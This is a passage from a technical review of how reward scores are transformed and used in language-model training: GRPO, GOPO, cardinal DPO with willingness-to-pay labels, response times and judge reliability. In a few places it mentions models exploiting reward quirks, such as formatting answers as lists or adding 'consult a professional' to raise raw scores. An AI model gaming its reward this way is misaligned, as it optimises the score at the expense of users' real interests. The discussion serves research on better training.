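The votes fit the raw scores just as well as they fit this definition of good, so someone has to decide that it matters little how far a response surpasses the reference. That is reasonable if the extra nine people in 1,000 liked a turn of phrase, but not if they were the only ones to notice a dangerous drug interaction.

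Wang and colleagues used models that are now old and small. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with reward models of 220 million parameters. Their data were Anthropic's datasets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that".

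At every KL divergence tested, two automated judges found that models trained on the transformed scores beat the starting model more often than models trained on the raw scores did. They also relied less on habits that raised the raw scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the solution predicts. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw scores.

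### Adding scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers often want responses to be helpful and harmless, so they train a reward model for each quality and add the scores. Wang and colleagues point out that a high score on one can then make up for a low score on the other. In their example, one response beats its reference 90% of the time on both qualities, while another beats its reference 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness.

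| | 90% and 90% | 45% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Sum of log-sigmoid scores | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Implied chance of being good on both | 81% | 45% |

Training on the raw sum favours neither response. Training on the transformed sum multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by 1.8, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying probabilities. The transformed sum is therefore the logarithm of the chance that a response is good on both qualities.

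This interpretation requires the two judgements of a given response to be independent, which they may not be if some people are lenient about everything. If the same 90% of people approved of the balanced response on both qualities, its chance of being good on both would be 90% instead of 81%.

Adding scores also makes best-of-n sampling depend on the gaps. If the balanced response beats its references 89% of the time instead of 90%, the raw sum puts it behind the other response, but the transformed sum still puts it well ahead. Each reward model still ranks the two responses in the same order, but the system returns a different one. In best-of-n experiments with up to 191 samples, the transformed sum gave better results than weighted sums of the raw scores. Wang and colleagues counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, which is close to what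 the transformed sum aims for. A developer willing to give up some helpfulness for a large gain in harmlessness would need a different measure.

### Why an accurate ranking can train slowly

The gaps between scores also affect how long training takes to reach the KL-penalised solution. Each update raises the probability of responses that score above the model's average and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to their distance from the average. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the language model is likely to produce, the updates are tiny, even if it ranks them perfectly.

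Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can work if it scores one good response far above all others.

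They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's comparisons and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before calculating the figures in the table.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Pairs of Pythia's responses ranked correctly |
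|---|---|---|
| Five trained models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed gaps | 0.11 | 100% |

The true score rose significantly more slowly with the squeezed model than with less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the trained models worked better than ArmoRM itself, although training against an imperfect reward model for too long can lower the true score. After one pass through the data, the increase in the true score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, so their exact values mean little.

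In a second experiment with several language models and four public reward models, training on the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own scores, but not the best true scores, because that reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, since the variance depends on which responses a language model tends to give. An accuracy benchmark tests only the order of a reward model's scores, so it cannot show how quickly a given language model will learn from them.

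### GRPO and the middle response

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the scores before using them. For each prompt, the language model generates a group of responses. Each response then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages, so GRPO treats scores as cardinal, with a separate zero and unit for each prompt.

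*OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) proves that the advantages have the same order as the scores. But changing the scores can change the advantages' sizes and signs, even if the order of the scores stays the same. If three responses in a group score 10, 9 and 0, their advantages are 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41, so training makes the middle response more likely. If the middle score is 1 instead of 9, the advantages are 1.41, −0.59 and −0.82, and training makes that response less likely.

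This problem disappears if the scores take only two values, as when a checker marks maths answers right or wrong, because any increasing transformation of two values is also a linear one. It also disappears with two responses per prompt. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the difference between the two scores. GRPO's early successes in mathematics therefore provide little evidence about how it handles graded scores.

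Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. If 15 of 16 responses have equal scores and one scores 0.001 more, its advantage is 3.87, the same as if it had scored 5 more. Some developers now subtract the average but skip the division. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, do this when rewarding fast programs, partly so that a random fluctuation in one program's running time doesn't dominate an update. Without the division, adding a constant to every score still leaves the advantages unchanged, but rescaling the scores changes them.

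### Replacing scores with ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go further and discard the scores after using them to rank the group. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons and are therefore better at telling which response is better than by how much. In Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), the best of G responses gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them:

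advantage = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1) / (G − 1).

The researchers compared GOPO with GRPO on three sizes of the Qwen3 language model. At every training step, the model generated eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, open-ended chat and following instructions. For summaries and chat, OpenAI's GPT-5 compared responses from the two trained models on five criteria and picked the winner by majority. The table shows how often GOPO won at the same stages of training, over eight or ten checkpoints and three sampling temperatures (settings for how random the responses are).

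| Model and task | GOPO's win rates | At the last checkpoint | Results below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 51% to 62% | 53% to 58% | 0 of 30 |
| 1.7B, chat | 47% to 57% | 50% to 54% | 8 of 30 |
| 4B, summaries | 46% to 60% | 49% to 54% | 5 of 30 |
| 4B, chat | 47% to 60% | 52% to 55% | 4 of 30 |
| 8B, summaries | 52% to 61% | 54% to 58% | 0 of 24 |
| 8B, chat | 46% to 59% | 56% to 59% | 5 of 24 |

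GOPO has a modest advantage overall, which is clearest for summaries with the smallest and largest models. It lost at 22 of the 168 combinations of checkpoint and temperature, which contradicts Choi and colleagues' claim that the GOPO model will at least tie wherever training stops. On instruction following, where a program checks whether responses meet explicit requirements, the 1.7B model with GOPO reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

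GOPO also matched GRPO's best average reward-model score on new prompts in about half as many steps. GOPO was ahead on both reward-model score and GPT-5's judgement, which suggests that it simply learned faster. If GRPO's weakness were that it relied on unreliable reward magnitudes, we might expect it to earn higher reward-model scores than GOPO but do worse in GPT-5's judgement.

One possible reason is the size of GOPO's updates. With eight responses, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, so a typical GOPO advantage is about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues give a single learning rate for both methods and report that GOPO moved away from the starting model faster. Some optimisers, such as Adam, would cancel much of the difference by rescaling each update, but larger advantages would still make the KL penalty relatively weaker. Multiplying GOPO's advantages by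 0.76 would bring them to the same typical size as GRPO's and show how much of the gain comes from using ranks.

### Equal spacing is a choice of gaps

GOPO passes the invariance test within each prompt, because no increasing transformation of the scores changes its advantages. Its updates still require numbers, which it gets by assuming that every step in the ranking is equally large. If four responses score 5, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, GOPO treats the gap between 5 and 0.02 as equal to the gap between 0.02 and 0.01.

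| Method | Score 5 | Score 0.02 | Score 0.01 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GOPO | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2 |
| Top response 1, others 0, then standardised | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

GRPO makes the second response less likely and GOPO makes it more likely. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between the first two responses means that 99% of people would choose the first, while the gap between the second and third means that only 50.25% would choose the second. GOPO treats both gaps as equal. If the reward model's small differences are mostly noise, GOPO amplifies that noise, but it also limits the damage if the reward of 5 is a mistake.

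The method in the last row also uses only the order, yet its advantages are almost the same as GRPO's. A developer therefore can't determine from the ranking alone whether to encourage the second response. Equal spacing may be a good default, but it needs support from experiments, like any other choice of gaps.

### Counting wins within a group

GOPO in effect rewards each response for its win rate against the other responses to the same prompt. If a response beats a share w of them, its advantage is 4w − 2.

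*Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses win rates to train image generators. In one experiment, researchers compared every pair of an existing model's scores for a group of images and used the resulting win rates as rewards. Training on the raw scores had made the images drift towards a dark style, and training on the win rates substantially reduced this drift. The scores came from the same model in both cases, so the improvement must have come from converting them to win rates. This is cleaner evidence for using order than a comparison between different reward models, although it concerns one fault in one kind of image generation.

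A reward based on comparisons can also reflect the gaps between responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages a preference model's pairwise scores for each response against the rest of the group, and this average can reflect how strongly the model favours the response. If we replace wins and losses in the four-response example with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the averages are 0.99, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.33, and standardising them gives almost the same advantages as GRPO. Averaging probabilities therefore keeps much of the pattern in the gaps that counting wins discards.

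When the reward is a response's win rate against the others in its group, the average reward is always one half, so no change to the language model can raise it. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO still updates the model on this reward. Training compares each response with others from the same model, so a response of the same quality wins less often as the model improves. Nash learning starts from a similar comparison between responses.

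Scoring responses against their group's average can defeat the purpose of a reward. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions, using a reward that penalised responses for repeating each other. With two responses per question, both receive the same penalty if they match, so the penalty cancels when GRPO subtracts their average. The rest of the reward favours the more popular answer. The model converged on majority answers, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward lowered the error to 0.08.

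Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute, since eight responses make 28 pairs and 16 make 120. *IRPM* (2026) reduces the compute needed by using pairwise data to train a judge that scores each response separately, but this again raises the question of what the scores mean.

### Rewards with units of their own

Differences in running time are easy to measure, but Chambon and colleagues found that the sizes of these differences made poor rewards for training a model to write fast code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and counted how many of its programs were correct and at least as fast as the typical human solution.

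| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Correctness and running time | 43.1% | 21.7% |
| Correctness and logarithm of running time | 42.5% | 21.2% |

A reward based on whether a program ranked in the top 30% of human solutions raised the last figure to 31.3% without reducing correctness. Saving one second may be a huge improvement on one problem and a trivial one on another, while a percentile compares solutions to the same problem. The test partly favours this method, because the test also uses percentiles and Chambon and colleagues selected the best of many versions. Still, the result shows that a precise physical scale, such as time in seconds, does not necessarily give the right gaps between scores for training.

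Probabilities are easier to compare across prompts. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small model on maths problems using a judge's estimate of the chance that each answer was correct. If answers with an estimate of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, and likewise for other estimates, the average estimate is the expected share of correct answers. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so that a difference of 0.1 would mean the same on every problem.

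When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on the estimates, accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when they trained on the answer key. Random rewards added only 0.65 points. The estimates were therefore useful, but the results don't show whether keeping their scale helped, because Agnihotri and Kapoor did not test a version with the division. The scale was also less reliable on hard problems, where the estimates averaged 0.28 but only 17% of answers were correct.

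Many open-ended tasks have no correct answer, so developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes one system that collects criteria from the web for individual questions and uses them as rewards in GRPO. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 relies on a rubric-guided judge, and the judge for Kimi K3 writes a rubric and then ranks responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

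In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own criteria and each criterion has a weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose, 2 for mentioning side effects and 1 for clear writing. A response with only the correct dose beats one that meets the other two criteria, by 5 to 3. If the correct dose were worth 2 points, the first response would lose by 2 to 3. The weights are explicit judgements about how much each quality matters, and changing them can change even the ranking of responses. A right-or-wrong reward is the special case with one criterion, so it needs no such judgement.

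*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses comparisons between responses to find criteria that a rubric has missed, then trains with GRPO. Because GRPO standardises the scores for each prompt, multiplying all the weights in one rubric by ten has no effect. In a question about drug doses, the weights can make the correct dose count for more than clear writing, but they cannot make the question itself count for more than other prompts.

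## Trade-offs between prompts and feedback that records strength

A language model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so training that improves its medical answers can make its essays worse. The KL penalty also limits how far the model can change overall. A developer choosing which improvements to pursue needs to know how much each one matters, and a record of which response won each comparison does not include this information.

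Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum, who wrote *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, looked for such trade-offs in a training run that used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model. With DPO, developers work backwards from the KL-penalised solution and treat

γ × ln(new probability / starting probability)

as a response's score. They then train the language model itself on the labels, using the Bradley–Terry loss. If γ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the gap between their scores grows by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14.

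Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 comparisons from a validation set. The average loss fell during training, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. The trained model begins identical to the starting model, so every gap is initially 0 and every loss is ln 2. A higher loss therefore means that the model has become relatively more likely to give the response that the labeller rejected. This makes the 27% the model's error rate on those comparisons. Some of these prompts may have got worse because the model had limited capacity and improved on others instead. But mistaken labels or poor generalisation would also raise the error rate, so the result doesn't show how often limited capacity was the cause.

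### Identical labels, different best models

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can select the best available model for every possible preference. The preference is the developer's own, so the result doesn't depend on disagreement between users.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model X gives the better answer to a medical question and model Y writes the better essay. The table shows two preferences a developer might have.

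| | X's advantage on the medical question | Y's advantage on the essay | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preference | 100 | 1 | X |
| Second preference | 1 | 100 | Y |

If two preferences produce the same labels but favor different models, any algorithm selects the same model under both and is wrong under one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help if the two preferences also agree on every other comparison between responses to the same prompt.

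Longer rankings don't record strength either. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) train language models on annotators' top choices from a larger set of responses, without first splitting them into pairs. This preserves more of what the annotators reported, and Tang and Feng found that it improved three language models. But both preferences in the table could produce the same ranking of responses to the medical question, no matter how many responses are ranked.

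Vote shares also fail to supply the weights, because the unit of Bradley–Terry scores is the noise in the judgements, which can differ between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make this explicit by writing the probability of choosing the better response as

σ(gap / q),

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula and q is the amount of noise for that prompt. An 88% vote could come from a gap of 2 with q at 1, or from a gap of 20 with q at 10.

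The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A labeller could also say whether they prefer the model with the better medical answer or the one with the better essay. This answer is also ordinal, but it distinguishes the two preferences in the table. Choices between lotteries could show the exact ratio between the values of the two improvements. Someone who is indifferent between a sure improvement to the essay and a 1% chance of the improvement to the medical answer values the medical improvement 100 times as much.

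The lottery has to involve both prompts, because lotteries over responses to a single prompt would establish the gaps between those responses, but the unit could still differ from prompt to prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer's preference over models allows a different added constant for each prompt but requires one unit for all of them. Ordinary comparisons do not establish that shared unit.

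Comparing whole models takes a lot of time. Whitfill and Slocum say that a labeller might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. That is a good reason not to ask people to compare general-purpose models, but it is a much weaker objection when the two models differ on only a few prompts. Whitfill and Slocum asked for comparisons of this narrower kind in one of their own experiments.

### Willingness to pay for a better answer

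Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay. A labeller ranks two responses and then enters the most they would spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. If w is the stated sum, the reward model is trained to minimise the average of

(score of better response − score of worse response − w)².

Suppose a labeller would pay $5 to correct a medical answer and $0.20 to tidy a sentence. The correction then counts as much as 25 such edits. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if dollar amounts are available for every prompt and every pair of responses, maximising the average score selects the best available model.

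They also adapted DPO to use these sums and called the result Cardinal DPO (CDPO). It applies the same squared error to the scores that DPO calculates from probabilities. At the start of training, the gap between the two responses' scores is 0 in every comparison, so ordinary DPO pushes equally hard on all of them. CDPO pushes 25 times as hard on the $5 correction as on the $0.20 one, and stops widening each gap once it matches the stated sum.

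The proof assumes that the developer's preferences over models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The value of a model is then the sum of its values on each prompt, so an improvement on one prompt is worth the same whatever the model does on the others. A developer who thinks a single disastrous answer would ruin the whole product does not have such preferences. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same however much money a person has. That is reasonable when an answer is worth a few dollars, but less so when it could prevent a fatal overdose, because the amount a person would pay may then depend mostly on what they can afford.

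Whitfill and Slocum collected sums for more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The five labellers were undergraduates and experienced freelancers. They earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with one another, and reported that stating a sum took 6–10% longer than choosing a response. One labeller valued a proper list of data structures at 6.34 over a response that read only "#NAME?". A more formal definition of the nuclear family received 0.13.

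Labellers valued some improvements in money and others relative to a reference improvement, which they gave a value of 1. Each pair in the training data had only one labeller, so errors in a single value do not average out. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the values contained useful information by checking how well the trained models' score gaps predicted those values on new pairs. The squared error was 56% smaller for CDPO than for DPO. CDPO had an advantage in this test because it minimises exactly this error during training, while DPO never receives the values. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose a fairer measure, the correlation between the sizes of the predicted and true gaps. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would change the squared error but not this correlation.

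### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers chose the better response to each prompt, stated their willingness to pay, and then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method selected a mixture of the two models, and Whitfill and Slocum counted the mixture as correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred.

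If there are three prompts and each model gives one fixed response to each, DPO favours the model that wins on two of the three, while CDPO favours the one with the larger total willingness to pay.

| | CDPO correct | DPO correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 cases | 90.27% | 83.29% |
| The 48 cases where the methods disagreed | 91.67% | 33.33% |

The whole difference comes from 28 cases. Counting wins and adding up the stated sums led to the same choice in 353 of the 401 cases, so ignoring strength usually did no harm. When the two methods disagreed, the sums predicted what labellers wanted far better. This is the most direct evidence that stated sums reflect trade-offs between prompts. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising results.

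The second experiment used simulated preferences. The researchers treated a reward model's scores for pairs of responses in UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, as the true scores. They gave CDPO the exact score gaps and DPO only the winners, then used each method to train Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. CDPO's average true score improved 50% more than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with large gaps. The experiment shows that training can make good use of accurate magnitudes, but it did not test whether people can provide them.

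The third experiment used the labellers' real values to train the same language model. The table's first five rows show how often each trained model favoured the response the labeller preferred.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
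| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

We would expect this pattern if CDPO traded improvements in style for improvements in substance. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that DPO wastes effort on style. That is fair if the labellers' values are right, but a user who cares about style would be worse off with CDPO.

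The results are weak, however. Choosing at random would score about 50% in the first row, so neither model had learned much about which response people prefer. CDPO won 55% more of its Arena-Hard contests than DPO, but it still won only 6% of them. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this table.

The results also depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty, γ, which is 0.1 in the table. When Whitfill and Slocum lowered it to 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response 65.0% of the time and DPO 50.0%. When they raised it to 0.25, both methods scored 34.0%. CDPO's advantage on this measure therefore ranged from 0 to 15 percentage points, depending on a setting unrelated to the feedback.

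### Doubts about the sums

Nobody in these experiments paid for an answer. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review as evidence that hypothetical sums are usually not very different from what people actually pay. Because the unit is arbitrary, it would do no harm if labellers inflated every sum by the same factor, but it would matter if they inflated only some, such as those for medical questions because those sound serious. Reviews of other goods can't rule this out for chatbot answers.

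A dollar is also worth more to some labellers than to others, so a wealthy labeller may offer $5 for an improvement that a poorer one values more but prices at $1. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each labeller's values by the standard deviation of those values, which assumes that everyone's preferences vary equally in strength. Labellers also price answers to other people's questions. A healthy labeller might offer very little for a correct drug dose that is vital to the person who asked.

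Mistral-7B is far smaller than the models that leading developers train today, and a larger model may face fewer trade-offs. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), provides some indirect evidence for this. It reports that Meta's Llama 3 team dropped the strength margins it had used for Llama 2 because they helped less as the models grew. But those margins came from a four-point scale and were not designed to weigh one prompt against another.

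Rough estimates of preference strength can be enough to identify the better model when the differences are large. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model makes a medical correction worth 100, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. If labellers understate the first value tenfold and overstate the other two tenfold, the first model still wins by 10 to 4, whereas a count of wins favours the second by two to one. Precision matters more when the totals are close, but choosing the wrong model then does less harm.

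### Grades and comparisons between preferences

Rating scales and graded comparisons are more common than sums of money. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of graded comparisons, were told to mark a response "much better" if it was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake. They were told to use the same grade for major differences in readability and formatting, so they had no way to record that a dangerous medical error matters more than a badly formatted list. The grades distinguish large differences from small ones on the same prompt, but they weren't designed to compare differences across prompts.

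*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that finer grades help a reward model generalise, provided the grades are right on average across the people who give them. This is a reason to keep the grades even if they can't be used to weigh one prompt against another.

Like the Llama 2 team, Khorasani and colleagues turn grades into equally spaced margins by default. They then train a small network to estimate a noise scale for each prompt. One comparison isn't enough to separate a prompt's noise from its score gap, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses. The network therefore relies on similarities between prompts, and Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that its estimates match the true noise. Their best version beat ordinary DPO on 68% of prompts in one test and 65% in another, based on scores from a separate reward model. That version also corrects for response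 length, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the grades.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask a question that needs no numbers at all. An annotator sees two preferences, such as A over B on one prompt and C over D on another, and says which is stronger. If the first is stronger, then

score of A − score of B > score of C − score of D.

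Suppes and Winet used the same kind of judgement in their example of a housewife choosing whether to improve her toaster or her floor waxer. Each answer is ordinal, but it links two prompts, so it provides information that the comparisons in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem lack. With enough such answers, the relative sizes of the gaps can be estimated fairly precisely.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea on UltraFeedback, where AI models had scored the responses. They used the scores to determine which preference was stronger in each pair of preferences, then hid the scores during training. One version of their method used every preference equally often as the stronger of the two. It ranked about 8 percentage points more of the test pairs of responses correctly than the best existing method, getting more weak preferences right but more strong ones wrong. Another version drew pairs of preferences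 at random, so strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger of the two. It ranked fewer test pairs correctly, but it estimated the size of the gaps between responses better and improved the model's own responses more.

A model can become more accurate while getting worse at the comparisons that matter most, because accuracy counts every pair equally. The answers about preference strength came from known scores, as in Whitfill and Slocum's simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer.

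Kaufmann and colleagues tested their method, ResponseRank, on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. ResponseRank sorts comparisons by some indication of how strong the preference is, then trains the reward model to reproduce this order in the gaps between the two responses' scores. It needs only the order of the indications, not their size, and it can restrict the sorting to comparisons from the same annotator. Sorting by how many of the four people agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry. Sorting by whether annotators called their preference "slight" or "clear" raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

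Agreement was thus the more useful signal, but it doesn't measure importance, since almost everyone may notice a spelling mistake that matters little. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. The 3.0-point difference therefore shows that information about strength can help a model learn the order, but it gives little evidence of whether the model learned which prompts matter most.

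### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times cost almost nothing to collect and don't disrupt the user. Liu and Netzer used them to study happiness, and several researchers have proposed adding them to AI training.

Most of these proposals rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and answers when the evidence for one reaches a threshold b. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, which represents the difference in utility. The model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry with a score gap of 2bv, but it also predicts how long each choice takes. The table shows its predictions with b set at 1.

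| Utility difference v | Share choosing the better option | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Raising the difference from 2 to 4 barely changes the votes but roughly halves the response time. Response times could therefore measure the difference when votes are nearly unanimous, which is when it is hardest to estimate from choices. If we count a choice of the better option as 1 and the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/b. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar relationship to adapt a reward model to new types of users.

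*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) extends this to people who disagree. Suppose seven people in ten prefer A by 1 and the other three prefer B by 4. With b at 1, A would get about 62% of the votes, although the average utility difference favours B by 0.5. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by an amount that depends on how long it took, and prove that the average of the results approaches the true average difference. This works even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. They can estimate b from the response times, mainly the fastest ones, so they don't need to know it in advance.

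A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The aim was to estimate how much weight people give on average to the size of the payment and to the delay. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored about 0.998, and a Bradley–Terry model without response times scored between 0.993 and 0.994. The improvement is real but tiny, and the choices were much simpler than those between two long responses to a prompt.

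The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, but some annotators are more cautious than others. Long responses also take longer to judge, whatever their quality, because they take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues used response times from MultiPref, comparing only times from the same annotator and grouping responses by length, but the results were poor. They suggest that the times were misleading because annotators also had to grade and explain their preferences. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so there is little other evidence from language models.

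A deeper problem is that response speed, like agreement, may measure how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. If annotators spot a typo faster than a dangerous drug interaction, the drift-diffusion model will assign the larger difference in utility to the typo. A choice between payments avoids this problem because the person already knows what is at stake.

### How reliable are comparisons and ratings?

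Developers have mostly avoided asking people for magnitudes because they expect the answers to be noisy, and individual ratings often are. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) examines how people score speech in a second language. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.371, which means that only about 37% of their variation reflected consistent differences between speakers, and they had a correlation of 0.62 with the consensus. By the standard formula, averaging the scores of five such raters would raise the reliability to about 0.75.

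Comparisons remove one source of this noise, which is differences in how strict annotators are. A strict annotator may score two responses 4 and 2 while a lenient one scores them 9 and 7, although both prefer the first by the same amount. Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who picked the best and worst items from a set gave significantly more reliable answers than people who rated each item. Chittepu and colleagues, like Whitfill and Slocum, ask annotators about the difference between responses, which also removes the effect of strictness. An annotator who tends to exaggerate would still overstate every difference.

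For AI judges, the usual view is similar. *SCAN* (2025) describes comparisons as typically more reliable than separate scores, but impractical when there are many models. Ranking 100 models by comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons per prompt.

*MindTailor* (2026), a study of chatbots for emotional support, measured how often three AI judges agreed on which of two responses was better. Each pair of judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 82% to 91% of the time when neither judge called a tie. In a 2023 study of other conversations, pairs of human judges agreed about 63% and 81% of the time, respectively. But judges who share a bias can agree and still be wrong. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists several known biases in AI comparisons, including sensitivity to the order of the responses and a preference for longer ones. Instead,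 it proposes having the judge score each answer separately against a fixed rubric.

Comparisons are least stable when the responses are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older, small OpenAI models as judges. When they scored each response separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap between the two sets of responses was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither difference was significant overall. When the same judges had to pick a winner, their choice changed on many questions when they repeated the comparison.

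A dataset of wins and losses gives an unstable verdict on two equally good responses as much weight as a verdict on a dangerous medical error. If the dataset also recorded a score gap of 0.19 or a stated value of $0.02, the developer could see that the unstable verdict should get almost no weight, even if neither figure was precise. The verdict would then do little harm.

The evidence on absolute scores also depends on the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) observes that researchers have tried to improve AI judges through better prompts, criteria and training, but have rarely tested the design of the numerical scale. Poor results on a 10-point scale may therefore reflect the scale as well as the judge's ability to measure strength.

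## Choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain

A reward model scores responses that already exist, but an AI agent that books flights or manages savings has to act before it knows the outcome. Each of its actions is therefore what decision theorists call a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

### What a ranking settles

Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. One lottery over these outcomes has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it gives at least as high a chance of A and at least as high a chance of getting either A or B, and at least one of these chances is higher. Bond and Lang applied this concept to groups of people.

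| Lottery | Chance of B or better | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of A or B | 100% | 50% |
| Even chance of A or C | 50% | 50% |
| B for certain | 100% | 0% |

The even chance of A or B dominates both of the others. To see why this holds under every increasing transformation, we can write a lottery's average utility as

u(C) + P(B or better) × [u(B) − u(C)] + P(A) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Both gaps in brackets are positive whatever numbers we use, so raising either probability without lowering the other raises the average. The choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C still depends on the sizes of the gaps, because neither option dominates the other.

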